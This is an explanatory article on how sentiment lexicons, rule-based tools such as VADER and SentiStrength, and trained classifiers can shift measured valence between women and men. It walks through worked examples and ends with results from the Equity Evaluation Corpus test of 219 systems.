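# Gender bias in sentiment analysis tools and lexicons, and its effect on measured emotional valence

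## How sentiment tools produce a valence score, and what counts as gender bias in them

Sentiment analysis uses software to estimate feeling or opinion from text. Companies apply it to customer reviews, and social scientists apply it to tweets, diaries, letters and speeches. It usually produces a score for valence, which is how positive or negative a word, text or feeling is. The idea of valence predates the software. In the 1950s, the psychologist Charles Osgood and colleagues asked people to rate words on scales such as good–bad, heavy–light and strong–weak. Saif Mohammad, who has built many of the field's word lists, recounts in *Sentiment Analysis* (2020) that the good–bad scale turned out to be the most prominent dimension of what words connote.

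Researchers often use valence scores to compare women with men, for example to test whether women write more cheerfully on a forum or whether newspapers describe female politicians less warmly than male ones. Such a comparison goes wrong if the tool makes different errors for the two groups. These errors can come from the words that refer to women and men in a text, or from differences in how women and men write. Researchers can't detect either kind of error from the score alone.

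What a valence score means depends partly on what the human raters were asked. In 2013 Amy Beth Warriner and colleagues published valence ratings for almost 14,000 English words. They asked raters how they themselves felt while reading each word, from 1 (happy) to 9 (unhappy), according to the instructions reprinted in *A Multidimensional Framework for Evaluating Lexical Semantic Change with Social Science Applications* (2024). The published scores reverse this scale, so "happiness" and "vacation" score about 8.5 and "rapist" scores 1.3. Other projects asked raters to guess what most people would say. For the NRC VAD lexicon, a list of about 55,000 English words and phrases, Mohammad (2025), in *NRC VAD Lexicon v2*, told raters to pick the answer that "most English speakers will agree with". That wording makes raters agree more, and it also means that the scores record a shared perception,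 including any associations with women and men that the raters have in common.

### Lexicons with rules

A sentiment lexicon is a list of words with a valence score for each, which people have assigned or a program has computed. Three lists come up constantly in comparisons of women and men:

- The NRC Emotion Lexicon marks 14,182 words yes or no for positive, negative and eight emotions such as joy and fear, according to Mohammad's catalogue, *Sentiment And Emotion Lexicons*.
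- The NRC VAD lexicon gives each term a graded score for valence, arousal (how excited or calm) and dominance (how powerful or weak). Version 2 runs from −1 to 1, and version 1 ran from 0 to 1.
- LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count) is a commercial program that computes the percentage of a text's words that fall in each of its categories, as LIWC's *How It Works* explains. It also combines some categories into a summary measure with the name "Emotional Tone".

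Simply counting listed words ignores how strong the words are and how grammar affects their meaning. A list that only marks words as positive or negative gives "The food here is exceptional" and "The food here is okay" the same score, because each contains one positive word. Many tools therefore grade words by strength and apply a few grammar rules.

SentiStrength, a program from Thelwall, Buckley and Paltoglou's group (*Sentiment strength detection for the social Web*, 2012), is one of the simpler sentiment tools. It gives every text a positive score from 1 to 5 and a negative score from −1 to −5. In the invented sentence "Really wonderful food but boring show", suppose the program's word list gives "wonderful" a 3 and "boring" a −2. "Really" is a booster that strengthens the next word, here by one point, so the positive score is +4 and the negative score is −2. An analyst who wants a single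 figure adds the two and gets +2.

The program scores how positive a text is by its strongest positive word, not by the sum of all its positive words. SentiStrength's *Frequently Asked Questions* warns that most long texts will therefore score high on both scales. The scores of an 800-word diary entry and a 12-word tweet are not comparable, so it matters if women and men in a sample write at different lengths.

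VADER, a free tool for social media text, adds up the scores of the words in a text. To build its lexicon, Hutto and Gilbert (2014) had ten people rate each of more than 9,000 words, emoticons and abbreviations from −4 to +4. They kept the roughly 7,500 whose average rating was not zero and whose ratings did not vary too widely. "Good" has a score of 1.9, "great" 3.1 and "horrible" −2.5.

One of their own sentences shows the arithmetic: "The food here is great, but the service is horrible". Only "great" and "horrible" are in the lexicon. VADER has a rule for "but", which halves the scores before it and multiplies those after it by 1.5:

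great: 3.1 × 0.5 = 1.55

horrible: −2.5 × 1.5 = −3.75

sum: x = 1.55 − 3.75 = −2.2

The program then squeezes the sum into the range from −1 to 1 with the formula

compound score = x / √(x² + 15)

which here gives −2.2 / √(4.84 + 15) = −0.49. By the usual cut-offs a text is positive at 0.05 or above, negative at −0.05 or below, and neutral in between, so this one is negative. VADER gives the clause after "but" three times the weight of the clause before it, and SentiStrength looks only for the strongest words, so a sentence of this shape can come out negative in one tool and positive in the other.

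The formula comes from Hutto, Klein and colleagues' *Source code for nltk.sentiment.vader*. For "The book was good." it gives 1.9 / √(1.9² + 15) = 0.4404, which matches the output listed in the developers' notes, reproduced in ecosyste.ms' *VADER-Sentiment-Analysis*. The same code adds 0.293 for a booster such as "very" and multiplies by −0.74 after a negation, so "very good" scores 0.49 and "not good" scores −0.34.

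Because of the squeeze, the same error in the word list changes the final score by different amounts, depending on the rest of the text. Suppose a word for a woman wrongly adds 0.5 to the sum. The compound score rises by 0.13 if the rest of the text sums to 0, but by only 0.04 if it sums to 4.

Hutto and Gilbert compared VADER's scores for about 4,200 tweets with the average judgement of 20 people. The correlation was 0.881, against 0.888 for a single human rater. That is a strong result for such a simple program, but it covers all the tweets together, so it would be much the same if the errors fell mostly on tweets by men, or if every tweet about a woman scored slightly too high.

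### Trained classifiers and prompted language models

A sentiment classifier is a program that has learned from labelled examples to assign valence or emotion to text. For example, its developers might collect thousands of film reviews with their star ratings, and an algorithm identifies which features of the text go with high and low ratings. Poria, Hazarika and colleagues (2020), in *Beneath the Tip of the Iceberg*, trace the development from early classifiers that mostly counted words to neural networks such as BERT, which first learns general patterns from a very large body of text and is then trained further on the labelled examples. They add that it is unclear whether the newer models learn how meanings combine in a sentence or merely pick up surface patterns.

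A classifier learns which words are more common in positive or negative training texts, whether or not those words express feeling. Thelwall and colleagues pointed out that one trained on political discussions will probably learn "Iraq", "Iran", "Palestine" and "Israel" as strong signs of negativity, since those names turn up in bad news and angry debates. In a naive Bayes classifier, one of the simplest kinds, a word that occurs in 3% of the positive training texts and 9% of the negative ones shifts a text's score by ln(3/9), or about −1.1, whatever the word means, and the same rule applies to "she" and "he".

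Analysts can also prompt a large language model to give a text a label or a number. *Using large language models to estimate features of multi-word expressions* (2024) describes doing this with ChatGPT-4o. The researchers tested different instructions on the 13,914 single words that Warriner's raters had scored, then used the best one to collect valence estimates for phrases. This is a sensible way to choose a prompt, but it favors prompts that make the model match the human ratings in every respect. If those ratings contain a gender association, the procedure gives no reason to expect the model's numbers to be free of it.

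Anyone can look up "sister" and "brother" in a lexicon and compare their scores. A neural classifier or language model has no such table of word scores, so the practical way to find out how it treats the two words is to run it on sentences that contain them.

### From word scores to a group average

Comparisons between groups need one more step, and with a graded lexicon it is usually a plain average. *Language-based Valence and Arousal Expressions between the United States and China* (2024) uses NRC VAD in this way on Twitter and Weibo posts. For each word in a post, the researchers take the number of times it occurs and its valence in the lexicon. Written out, the average is

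valence of post = Σ (occurrences of word × valence of word) / number of words in post

In an invented example, the four words in the post "lovely party, cold rain" might score 0.8, 0.6, −0.3 and −0.1, which sum to 1.0 and give the post an average of 0.25. If a group's other two posts score 0.10 and −0.05, the group's average is 0.10.

Small choices in this calculation can change the score. If the total word count used to compute the average includes words missing from the lexicon, each missing word counts as a zero. Zero is neutral on a scale from −1 to 1, but it is the most negative score possible on the older 0-to-1 scale. On that older scale, a group that uses more slang would look more negative simply because the lexicon lacks more of its words. Averaging over posts also gives a person who posts daily far more weight than one who posts monthly.

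In *Practical and Ethical Considerations in the Effective use of Emotion and Sentiment Lexicons* (2020), Mohammad advises users of such lists to treat the scores as relative. A valence of 0.6 means only that a word ranks above one with 0.5. Mohammad recommends making comparisons over hundreds or thousands of texts and warns against inferring anything about a single sentence from its words. Mohammad also asks researchers to make claims about the use of emotion words and to be more cautious about claiming what the speakers felt.

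Large samples reduce the effect of random error. If a tool scores some women's posts too high and others too low, the average over 10,000 posts will be about right. If it always scores them 0.04 too high, the average will also be 0.04 too high, and the narrow margin of error will make the result look more trustworthy than it is.

### Where a gap between women and men can come from

Suppose an analyst scores a forum's posts and finds that women's posts average 0.10 higher than men's. This difference in average measured valence between two groups at one time is the baseline gap. It may reflect a difference between the women and men on the forum, or it may come from the tool.

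A text can involve several people's feelings. In one of Mohammad's examples, Drew remarks that Jamie could not stop gushing about a television episode. The enthusiasm is Jamie's, and Drew may have hated the episode. Most tools give the sentence one score, and the analyst has to decide whose feeling it represents. So the gender of the writer and the gender of the person in the text can both affect a score, but in different ways.

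Bias by person mentioned is a difference in score between texts that differ only in the gender of the person they are about. If a lexicon gives "sister" 0.5 and "brother" 0.3, "My sister fixed the car" averages 0.04 more over its five words than "My brother fixed the car", although both report the same event in the same tone. The difference is the same whoever wrote the sentences. Scoring such pairs, with only the gendered words or names changed, is called a gender-swap test.

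Bias by author is a difference in a tool's accuracy between texts written by women and texts written by men. Suppose two equally unhappy colleagues describe their work. She writes "I am miserable in this job", and he writes "Another Monday, another pile of forms". A lexicon detects negative sentiment in the first sentence but not the second. One pair is not enough to show bias, since many men write "miserable" and many women complain about forms, so the difference must appear across many texts. Suppose 100 women and 100 men each write one post, and 40 posts in each group express sadness. If the tool correctly labels 80% of the women's sad posts but only 60% of the men's, with no false alarms, it counts 32 sad women and 24 sad men instead of 40 of each. Unequal accuracy does not always produce a gap in average valence, because a tool that misses men's joy as often as their sadness may still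 get the men's average roughly right.

A gap between women's and men's average scores can also be real. For example, a hospital might move its nurses, who are mostly women, to night shifts and leave its porters, who are mostly men, on days. If the nurses get tired and write more negative messages, a tool that scores every message correctly will give women a lower average. But that average measures what people wrote, which may differ from how they felt. The porters might be just as unhappy but complain less in their messages because they think complaining at work is unmanly.

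The measured gap is the real difference in the texts plus whatever the two biases add or take away. That is one known number and three unknown ones. The figures below are invented, with positive numbers meaning a higher score for women:

| Forum | Real difference | Added by bias by person mentioned | Added by bias by author | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| B | 0 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
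| C | 0.15 | 0 | −0.05 | 0.10 |
| D | −0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

On forum D, the men's posts are actually more positive. Collecting more posts would not help the analyst tell the four forums apart, because all four would still converge on 0.10. The analyst needs information from outside the scores. A gender-swap test can expose bias by person mentioned but not bias by author, because the test sentences have no female or male author whose style could differ. To detect bias by author, someone has to judge a sample of real texts by women and men independently of the tool, or ask the writers how they felt. This bias is less of a problem in a study that follows the same people over time, because an error that adds the same amount to a group's score at both dates cancels out when the change is calculated.

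The two biases can also mix in a single comparison. Suppose a tool adds 0.05 to any post that mentions a woman, and that 60% of women's posts do so but only 30% of men's. The women's average then rises by 0.030 and the men's by 0.015. This puts women 0.015 ahead in a comparison of authors, even though the bias depends only on whom a post mentions.

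## Gender associations in word ratings and sentiment lexicons

If a lexicon-based tool scores a sentence about a sister differently from the same sentence about a brother, the difference comes from its word list, in which most scores were supplied by human raters. The raters may have found "sister" a warmer word than "brother". They may also have given high scores to words used mostly in writing about women, such as "bride", and low scores to words used mostly in writing about men, such as "soldier". If female and male raters disagree about a word, its published score depends on how many of each took part.

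### How raters produce a word's score

The Warriner ratings came from US residents who signed up on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They rated words in lists of about 350, each of which took about 14 minutes and paid 75 cents. The researchers gathered at least 18 usable valence ratings for nearly every word and published each word's average. In 9% of the completed lists, the ratings ran opposite to everyone else's, with words like "jail" rated as very happy, so the researchers reversed those ratings.

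An average of 20 ratings is not very precise. Individual ratings of a word had a typical standard deviation of 1.68 points, so the average of 20 ratings has a standard error of 1.68 / √20 = 0.38. The difference between two words with separate raters has a standard error of √2 × 0.38 = 0.53, so the 95% margin of error is about one point on the nine-point scale. If "aunt" scored 0.6 higher than "uncle", the gap could easily be due to chance in who rated each word. It would still remain in the lexicon and inflate the score of every text that mentions an aunt.

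The NRC VAD lexicon avoids numerical ratings. Its raters see a few words at a time and pick the most positive and the least positive, a method called best–worst scaling. Mohammad turns the choices into a score with a simple count:

score = (times chosen as most positive − times chosen as least positive) / number of judgments

In best–worst scaling, a word that raters chose as most positive in 14 of 40 judgments and least positive in 2 gets a score of (14 − 2) / 40 = 0.30. Mohammad, in *Obtaining Reliable Human Ratings of Valence, Arousal, and Dominance*, found these scores much more reliable than those of existing lexicons. The method also removes one possible difference between female and male raters. On a nine-point scale, someone who always rates a point higher than other people raises the score of every word. Best–worst scaling prevents this because each judgment requires one most positive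 and one least positive word, though women and men can still rank the words differently.

### What one gendered noun does to a text

Some of the clearest scores for gendered nouns come from affect control theory, a sociological theory of how feelings about social roles guide behavior. Its dictionaries score roles and relationships for evaluation, which corresponds to valence, and also for potency (how powerful) and activity (how lively). The scores run from about −4 to 4, with zero as neutral. These are some entries from *Equations and Concepts Averaged Across Sexes*:

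| Term | Evaluation (valence) | Potency | Activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| big sister | 1.79 | 1.19 | 1.06 |
| big brother | 1.75 | 1.84 | 1.37 |
| boyfriend | 1.72 | 1.37 | 1.08 |
| boy | 1.14 | 1.05 | 1.77 |
| boss | 0.44 | 2.09 | 0.82 |

If nine of the ten scored terms in a text add up to 4.50 and the tenth is "big brother", the average valence is (4.50 + 1.75) / 10 = 0.625. If the tenth is "big sister", the average is 0.629, a difference too small to notice. Replacing "boy" with "boyfriend" changes the average by 0.058, more than fourteen times as much, although both words refer to a male. The sibling pair differs more in potency, where replacing "big brother" with "big sister" lowers the average by 0.065. A pair of words that is balanced in valence may therefore be unbalanced on another scale in the same dictionary.

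Swapping one gendered word for its counterpart changes a text's average score by the difference between the two words' scores divided by the number of scored words. If the scores differ by a full point, the average changes by 0.1 in a text with ten scored words and by 0.01 in a text with a hundred. The effect therefore matters for tweets, headlines and survey answers, but hardly matters for long letters unless they name the person in every sentence.

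Mentioning a sibling has a bigger effect than the sibling's gender. Replacing a neutral term with either sibling term raises the ten-term average by about 0.18. If the women in a sample write about their siblings more often than the men do, the women's average goes up, even though a gender-swap test on "big sister" and "big brother" would show almost no difference.

Some tools are less prone to this problem. VADER's list has no neutral words, so a noun like "sister" affects the score only if raters judged it positive or negative. Swapping the two words of a pair can't change the score if neither is in the list, but if only one is, the two sentences' scores differ by that word's full score. In SentiStrength, a listed noun with a mildly positive score makes no difference if the text also contains "wonderful".

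Word lists with only yes-or-no labels can produce more abrupt errors. The annotators of the NRC Emotion Lexicon marked "woman" as associated with anger, perhaps because of the saying "Hell hath no fury like a woman scorned". A program that uses such a list to count anger words finds one in "The woman bought a ticket".

### Words with feminine or masculine associations

Many words in a text about a woman have a feminine or masculine association, even though most do not refer to women. Earlier research had classed "flute" and "heaven" as feminine, for example, and "cigar" and "guitar" as masculine. In *The Glasgow Norms*, Scott, Keitel and colleagues (2018) asked 829 people from the University of Glasgow community to rate 5,553 words on nine scales, including valence, from 1 to 9, and gender association, on a seven-point scale from feminine to masculine. Each word received about 33 ratings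 per scale.

The correlation between masculine association and valence was −0.42, so feminine words tended to be more positive. The standard deviation was 1.55 for valence and 0.91 for gender association. Assuming a linear relationship, a word that is one point more feminine is about 0.7 points more positive (0.42 × 1.55 / 0.91).

This effect does not shrink as texts get longer, unlike the effect of a single noun. Suppose the words in women's posts are on average 0.2 points more feminine than those in men's posts. If the words follow the general trend, the average valence of women's posts will be about 0.14 points higher on the nine-point scale, whether the posts have ten words or a thousand.

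The −0.42 calls for caution because the same people rated a word on all nine scales, and someone who likes the word "heaven" may for that reason find it more feminine. Scott and colleagues made this less likely by having people finish a list on one scale before starting the next, in random order. Their gender ratings also correlate at 0.96 with an older set over 336 shared words, so the ratings are at least not haphazard.

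Caliskan, Ajay and colleagues (2022), in *Gender Bias in Word Embeddings*, measured the gender associations of words using word embeddings instead of human ratings. A word embedding represents a word as a list of numbers (300 in this study), which an algorithm computes from the words that appear near it in a large collection of text. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar numbers. The researchers used two popular sets of embeddings, GloVe and fastText, which their developers had computed from hundreds of billions of words of web text.

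For every word they calculated its similarity to eight female words (female, she, her, hers, woman, girl, daughter, sister) and to eight male ones (male, he, him, his, man, boy, son, brother). The gender association is then

(mean similarity to the female words − mean similarity to the male words) / standard deviation of all 16 similarities

If a word has a mean similarity of 0.30 to the female words and 0.26 to the male words, with a standard deviation of 0.08, its association is 0.5. By convention that is a medium-sized female association, and 0.8 is a large one. A negative number means a male association. The researchers calculated this for more than 19,600 words in version 1 of the NRC VAD lexicon and correlated the results with the human scores:

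| Correlation of female association with | GloVe, all words | fastText, all words | GloVe, large associations only | fastText, large associations only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valence | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Arousal | −0.12 | −0.12 | −0.16 | −0.12 |
| Dominance | −0.20 | −0.07 | −0.28 | −0.09 |

Female-associated words score higher on valence, and male-associated words score higher on arousal and dominance. Caliskan and colleagues connect the valence result with the "women are wonderful" effect, the social psychology finding that people tend to evaluate women as a group more favorably than men. Positive words in this lexicon usually score high on dominance too (the correlation is 0.49), but female-associated words go against that pattern. According to Mohammad, research on social perception also calls dominance "competence", so a comparison could favor women on valence but men on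 dominance.

But the valence correlations are weak. A correlation of 0.14 means that gender association accounts for about 2% of the variation in the words' valence ranks, and 0.07 means about half a percent. With almost 20,000 words, even a tiny correlation is statistically significant. These results support the view that words associated with women are slightly more positive, but the effect is much smaller than in the Glasgow ratings. The two studies measured different things, which may explain the gap. People who rate "heaven" for femininity probably rely on stereotypes, whereas an embedding reflects all the words that appear near it on web pages.

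The tilt is slight overall, but it differs greatly between kinds of text. Caliskan and colleagues took the 1,000 most frequent words with a clear female association in GloVe and used an algorithm to sort them into 11 groups. Some groups held words about beauty, fashion and cooking, such as "delightful" and "gorgeous". Two consisted of pornographic terms and sexual profanities, including slurs for women. The groups of male-associated words included sports, engineering, religion and war. Wedding blogs and abusive tweets will both contain many female-associated words, but these will raise measured valence in the blogs and lower it in the tweets.

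Occupations can have a similar effect. In the Warriner ratings, "librarian" is a positive word, while "lawyer" falls below the middle of the list. "Firefighter" is positive and "police officer" is negative. In a set of short biographies where more of the women are librarians and more of the men are lawyers, the women's biographies would score higher even if the writers expressed no opinion of anyone.

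These associations carry over to classifiers that take NRC VAD scores as input and to studies that use the lexicon to compare texts about women and men.

### Words that women and men use differently

A lexicon gives each word one valence, but the same word can be positive in one person's writing and negative in another's. In 2013, Svitlana Volkova and colleagues described words whose polarity depends on the writer's gender, such as "weakness". The word is positive in "Cheesecake is my weakness" but negative in "The audit found a weakness in every department".

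As an invented example, suppose the friendly use deserves a valence of 0.3 and the critical use −0.6, but the lexicon rates the word −0.5. In this example, 60% of women's uses are friendly, compared with only 20% of men's.

women's correct average: 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × (−0.6) = −0.06

men's correct average: 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × (−0.6) = −0.42

The lexicon scores the word 0.44 too low for women and 0.08 too low for men, which is a case of bias by author. One such word has little effect on a whole text, but a slang-heavy forum could have many of them.

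Raters can't prevent this problem by being careful, because they see the word alone. The Glasgow ratings include 379 ambiguous words that some people rated alone and others rated with a hint about the meaning. When "shell" appeared alone, its ratings were usually closer to those for a seashell than to those for a military shell, though they did not match either exactly. An isolated word's score reflects the mix of meanings that came to the raters' minds, which may differ from the mix in women's posts or in men's.

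### Women and men as raters

Women and men largely agree about which words are pleasant. Huerta-Chavez, Llamas-Alonso and Angulo-Chavira (2025), in *Mexican Spanish adaptation for the Affective Norms for English Words (ANEW)*, collected ratings of 1,028 words from 561 women and 192 men. The women's and men's average valence ratings correlated at 0.94. The correlation between random halves of the whole sample was barely higher, at 0.96, even though the men's averages were based on only about 17 raters per word.

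Even with such a high correlation, ratings can differ by a constant amount, and the men rated words slightly higher than the women did. On the nine-point scale, negative words averaged 3.37 among men and 3.10 among women, and positive words averaged 6.70 and 6.60. About three quarters of the raters were women, so the published scores are closer to the women's ratings. Giving both genders equal weight would raise the average score for negative words by about 0.07, which is too little to matter in most studies.

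Polish data show a similar difference for whole sentences. *The Affective Norms for Polish Short Texts (ANPST) Database Properties* (Imbir, 2017) reports ratings of 718 short texts by more than 1,000 female and 1,000 male students in Warsaw. Women's ratings averaged 4.67 and men's 4.82. The spread differed more than the averages, with a standard deviation across texts of 1.98 for women and 1.58 for men, so women placed pleasant and unpleasant texts about 25% further apart. In the Mexican ratings, the distance between the average positive and the average negative word was only 5% larger for women (3.50 points) than for men (3.33).

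This pattern is not universal. Huerta-Chavez and colleagues mention an earlier study in Spain that found no gender differences, and one in Argentina in which women rated positive words as more pleasant than men did. Mohammad found statistically significant differences between demographic groups' ratings even with best–worst scaling.

Women's and men's valence ratings in the Warriner data have a correlation of only 0.79, but most of the disagreement probably has little to do with gender. Only about 13 women and 8 men rated each word, so the averages are noisy, and splitting the same raters by age or education gives similar correlations of 0.82 and 0.83. Men's ratings averaged 5.13 and women's 5.00. Fewer than 100 of the almost 14,000 words showed a gender difference in valence at the 1% significance level, while chance alone should produce about 140. However, the differences cluster in a few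 subjects, which is harder to attribute to chance. Men gave higher ratings to weapons, sexual terms and swear words.

A panel of mostly female or mostly male raters can skew comparisons between women's and men's texts when one group more often uses words that women and men rate differently. The imbalance alone does not create a gap, because a tool applies the same word list to both groups. For example, if male hunters write happily about their rifles and a mostly female panel has given "rifle" a low score, the hunters' posts will seem more negative than they are. The same lexicon might cause no problem on a gardening forum.

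### Can an accurate lexicon be biased?

For some research, gender differences in word ratings are not bias. If people really do find "mother" a more pleasant word than "father", giving both words the same score would misrepresent what people think. A psychologist who studies what English speakers associate with family roles, for example, wants to measure those differences.

Word ratings can mislead an analyst who uses them to measure a writer's mood. "My mother signed the form" and "My father signed the form" report the same event without any sign of feeling. Raters' fondness for the word "mother" is not evidence of the writer's mood, so a score that is accurate for the word can be wrong for the text.

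The objection does show that a correlation between femininity and valence is not a measure of bias. "War" is a masculine word, and its low valence is accurate because people who write about a war are usually describing something terrible. If men write about wars more than women do, their texts really are more negative on average, and a tool that scores them that way is correct. A fair lexicon could therefore still show part of the −0.42 correlation in the Glasgow ratings, but the size of that part can't be determined from the ratings.

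"Lawyer" may have a low valence score because people dislike lawyers, or because they tend to need one when something has gone wrong. The low score is informative in a complaint about a divorce but is noise in a list of a school's former pupils. Whether a score misleads depends on the texts, so analysts have to check the words that drive a result in their own sample.

A lexicon's accuracy also depends on whose reactions it is supposed to record. The Glasgow raters were 72% women, and the average age of the whole group was about 22. The Warriner raters were Americans who did small online jobs in 2012. The average ratings may describe these groups' reactions well but fit poorly when a historian uses them to score the letters of Victorian husbands and wives.

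## How trained classifiers learn gender associations, and the first large test of them

A trained classifier learns its associations for a word from the labelled texts that contain it, so it can treat "she" as a sign of joy even if human raters find the word neutral. *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2018) was the first large test for such associations. It examined 219 sets of predictions from 50 research teams. About three quarters of these consistently gave higher scores to sentences about one gender than to otherwise identical sentences about the other, though most of the differences were small.

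### How a linear classifier comes to use "she"

The simplest trained classifiers are linear. They store one number, or weight, for each word and add up the weights of the words in a text. In logistic regression, a common method of this kind, the sum determines the probability that a text is joyful:

z = b + sum of the weights of the text's words

probability of joy = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here b is a starting value that is the same for every text.

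Suppose training starts with b and all the weights at zero, which gives every text a probability of 50%. The algorithm compares these predictions with the human labels, then raises the weights of words in texts it scored too low and lowers the weights of words in texts it scored too high. In an invented training set, 100 tweets contain "she", and annotators labelled 60 of them joyful. The first predictions are 0.5 too low for those 60 and 0.5 too high for the other 40. The errors sum to 60 × 0.5 − 40 × 0.5 = 10, so the weight of "she" goes up. When training converges, the average prediction for these 100 tweets is 60%.

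Suppose also that 45 of 100 tweets with "he" are joyful, that half of the tweets with neither word are joyful, and that no tweet contains both. If the classifier knows no other words, it ends up with b = 0 and these weights:

she: ln(0.60 / 0.40) = 0.41

he: ln(0.45 / 0.55) = −0.20

From then on, the classifier gives "She parked the car" a 60% probability of being joyful and "He parked the car" a 45% probability.

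A larger vocabulary can remove this difference. Suppose 90% of tweets with "happy" and 40% of tweets without it are joyful, regardless of pronoun, and "happy" occurs in 40% of the "she" tweets but 10% of the "he" tweets. The joyful shares are still 60% for "she" (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.4) and 45% for "he" (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.4). A classifier with "happy" in its vocabulary can account for the whole pattern with that word, so the best weights for "she" and "he" are zero.

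Real classifiers rarely do this well. People express joy in thousands of ways, and many of them, such as "nailed the audition", are too rare in the training texts for the classifier to learn. The classifier then associates some of the joy with common words from the same tweets, including "she". Many training methods also penalize large weights to keep the classifier from memorizing its training texts. This penalty keeps the weight of "happy" below its ideal value, and the classifier partly compensates by giving weight to "she", which often occurs in the same tweets.

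*Enhancing Model Robustness and Fairness with Causality* (2021) calls a word like this a spurious feature, because it correlates with the label without expressing any feeling, like the country names that a classifier learns from political discussions. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) tested how far classifiers depend on such features. They asked people to reverse the sentiment of texts with as few changes as possible, which left most of the incidental words in place. Classifiers trained on the original texts failed on the revised ones, partly because they had learned to rely on mentions of a film's genre.

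Gendered words can gain influence this way. *Social Norm Bias* (2021) examines linear classifiers that sort biographies by occupation, and lists "mother", "daughter" and "sister" among the words that affect some of the classifiers. The learning method is the same as in sentiment analysis, though the task is different. The paper also notes that examining word weights one at a time misses the joint effect of several words.

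### Embeddings, lexicons and annotators

A classifier can learn a gender association even if its labelled texts contain no gendered words. Many classifiers represent each word by its embedding, a list of numbers. In an invented example with two numbers per word, "lovely" is (0.8, 0.5), "she" is (0.1, 0.4) and "he" is (0.1, −0.3). Training on texts with words like "lovely" might give the first number a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 0.5. "She" then adds 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.30 to the sentiment score and "he" adds 0.1 − 0.5 × 0.3 = −0.05, although neither word appeared in the training texts.

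*The effects of gender bias in word embeddings on depression prediction* (2022) describes this kind of transfer in classifiers that look for depression in clinical notes. The researchers compared predictions for 312 pairs of notes with opposite gender pronouns. Models trained on the original data gave the two versions different results in 10 to 30 pairs, or about 3% to 10%. Clinical and biomedical embeddings were biased towards men, while general-purpose embeddings were biased towards women, so two developers using the same labelled notes could get opposite biases if they chose different embeddings.

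Classifiers can also pick up gender associations from sentiment lexicons. Many systems in the 2018 test used scores from word lists such as the NRC lexicons as additional input. A classifier that receives the number of anger words in a tweet learns a single weight for that count, mostly from words like "furious". The NRC Emotion Lexicon also marks "woman" as an anger word, so through that count "woman" would raise the anger score as much as "furious" does.

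Annotators can introduce gender bias through their labels. If they rate "she shouted" as angrier than "he shouted", a classifier trained on those labels will learn the same difference. There is some evidence of uneven labelling, though it concerns the gender of the writers rather than the people described. *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (2026) uses 1,001 descriptions of events, each written about a known emotion. Five annotators per text tried to identify the emotion after the emotion word was removed. They were wrong 27.8% of the time for men's texts and 23.6% for women's. The annotators may have misread the men, or the men may have written descriptions that revealed less. Either way, a classifier trained on the annotators' labels would learn from labels that were wrong more often for men's texts.

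Researchers can also look for associations directly in the training texts. In *Blacks is to Anger as Whites is to Joy?*, Kadan, Deepak P. and colleagues (2023) examined several collections used to train language models, the largest of which was a copy of English Wikipedia with 96 million sentences. They checked whether sentences containing a joy word such as "happy" also contained a word for a particular social group. This is a rough measure, since "She was happy that he left" counts towards joy for both women and men. It also doesn't show how much of an association a trained classifier has absorbed, which takes a gender-swap test. In one such test, an emotion classifier that Kadan and colleagues built gave "He eventually wants to become a doctor" a joy score of 0.700, but the score was 0.506 when "He" was replaced with "She".

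### The Equity Evaluation Corpus

Kiritchenko and Mohammad built a large set of such sentences, the Equity Evaluation Corpus, for a research competition in 2018. The teams' programs had to score English tweets from 0 to 1 for the intensity of anger, fear, joy or sadness, or for valence, where 1 is the most positive. The score was supposed to represent the writer's state of mind. Each team also had to score the corpus, without being told where its sentences came from. The organizers explained its purpose only after the competition, so no team could tune its system to pass.

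All 8,640 sentences come from 11 templates, shown here with examples filled in:

| Example sentence | Role of the person mentioned | Sentences from the template |
|---|---|---|
| My aunt feels miserable. | has the feeling | 1,200 |
| The situation makes this boy feel glad. | has the feeling | 1,200 |
| I made Ellen feel irritated. | has the feeling | 1,200 |
| My uncle made me feel scared. | causes the feeling | 1,200 |
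| Jamel found himself in a grim situation. | is in the situation | 1,200 |
| She told us all about the recent hilarious events. | reports the events | 1,200 |
| The conversation with my dad was vexing. | takes part in the conversation | 1,200 |
| I saw Nancy in the market. | no emotion word | 60 |
| I talked to my son yesterday. | no emotion word | 60 |
| Tia goes to the school in our neighborhood. | no emotion word | 60 |
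| This man has two children. | no emotion word | 60 |

The slot for the person takes 60 values. Forty are first names, ten each for African American women, African American men, European American women and European American men. The other 20 form ten matched pairs: she/he, this woman/this man, this girl/this boy, and "my" followed by sister/brother, daughter/son, wife/husband, girlfriend/boyfriend, mother/father, aunt/uncle or mom/dad. Each of the first seven templates also takes 20 emotion words, five for each of the four emotions, so each produces 60 × 20 = 1,200 sentences.

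Kiritchenko and Mohammad used templates instead of swapping the gendered words in real tweets, for reasons they explain in the slides for their talk. A tweet may mention several people, whose pronouns would all have to stay consistent, and it can express several emotions towards different people. Many names in tweets also belong to celebrities. The template sentences avoid these problems but are much simpler than most of what people write.

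For every combination of template and emotion word, Kiritchenko and Mohammad made eleven comparisons. Ten were between the two versions of a matched pair, such as "my mom" and "my dad". The names have no natural counterparts, so the eleventh comparison was between the average score for the 20 female names and the average for the 20 male names. The total for each submission was

11 × (7 × 20 + 4) = 1,584 pairs of scores

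The names account for only 144 of these, so the results depend mostly on ten pairs of words.

A paired t-test then showed whether a submission's differences (female score minus male score) leaned consistently to one side:

t = mean difference / (standard deviation of the differences / √1,584)

Kiritchenko and Mohammad ran 438 tests, one for gender and one for race on each of the 219 submissions. At the usual significance level of 0.05, about one in 20 of these tests, or 22 in total, would have found a significant difference by chance even if no system had any bias. They therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests, and counted a difference as significant only if its p-value was below 0.05 / 438, or about 0.0001.

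### Results for women and men

| Task | Submissions | Female phrases scored higher | Male phrases scored higher | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 46 | 21 | 13 | 12 |
| Fear | 46 | 12 | 23 | 11 |
| Joy | 45 | 25 | 8 | 12 |
| Sadness | 46 | 18 | 16 | 12 |
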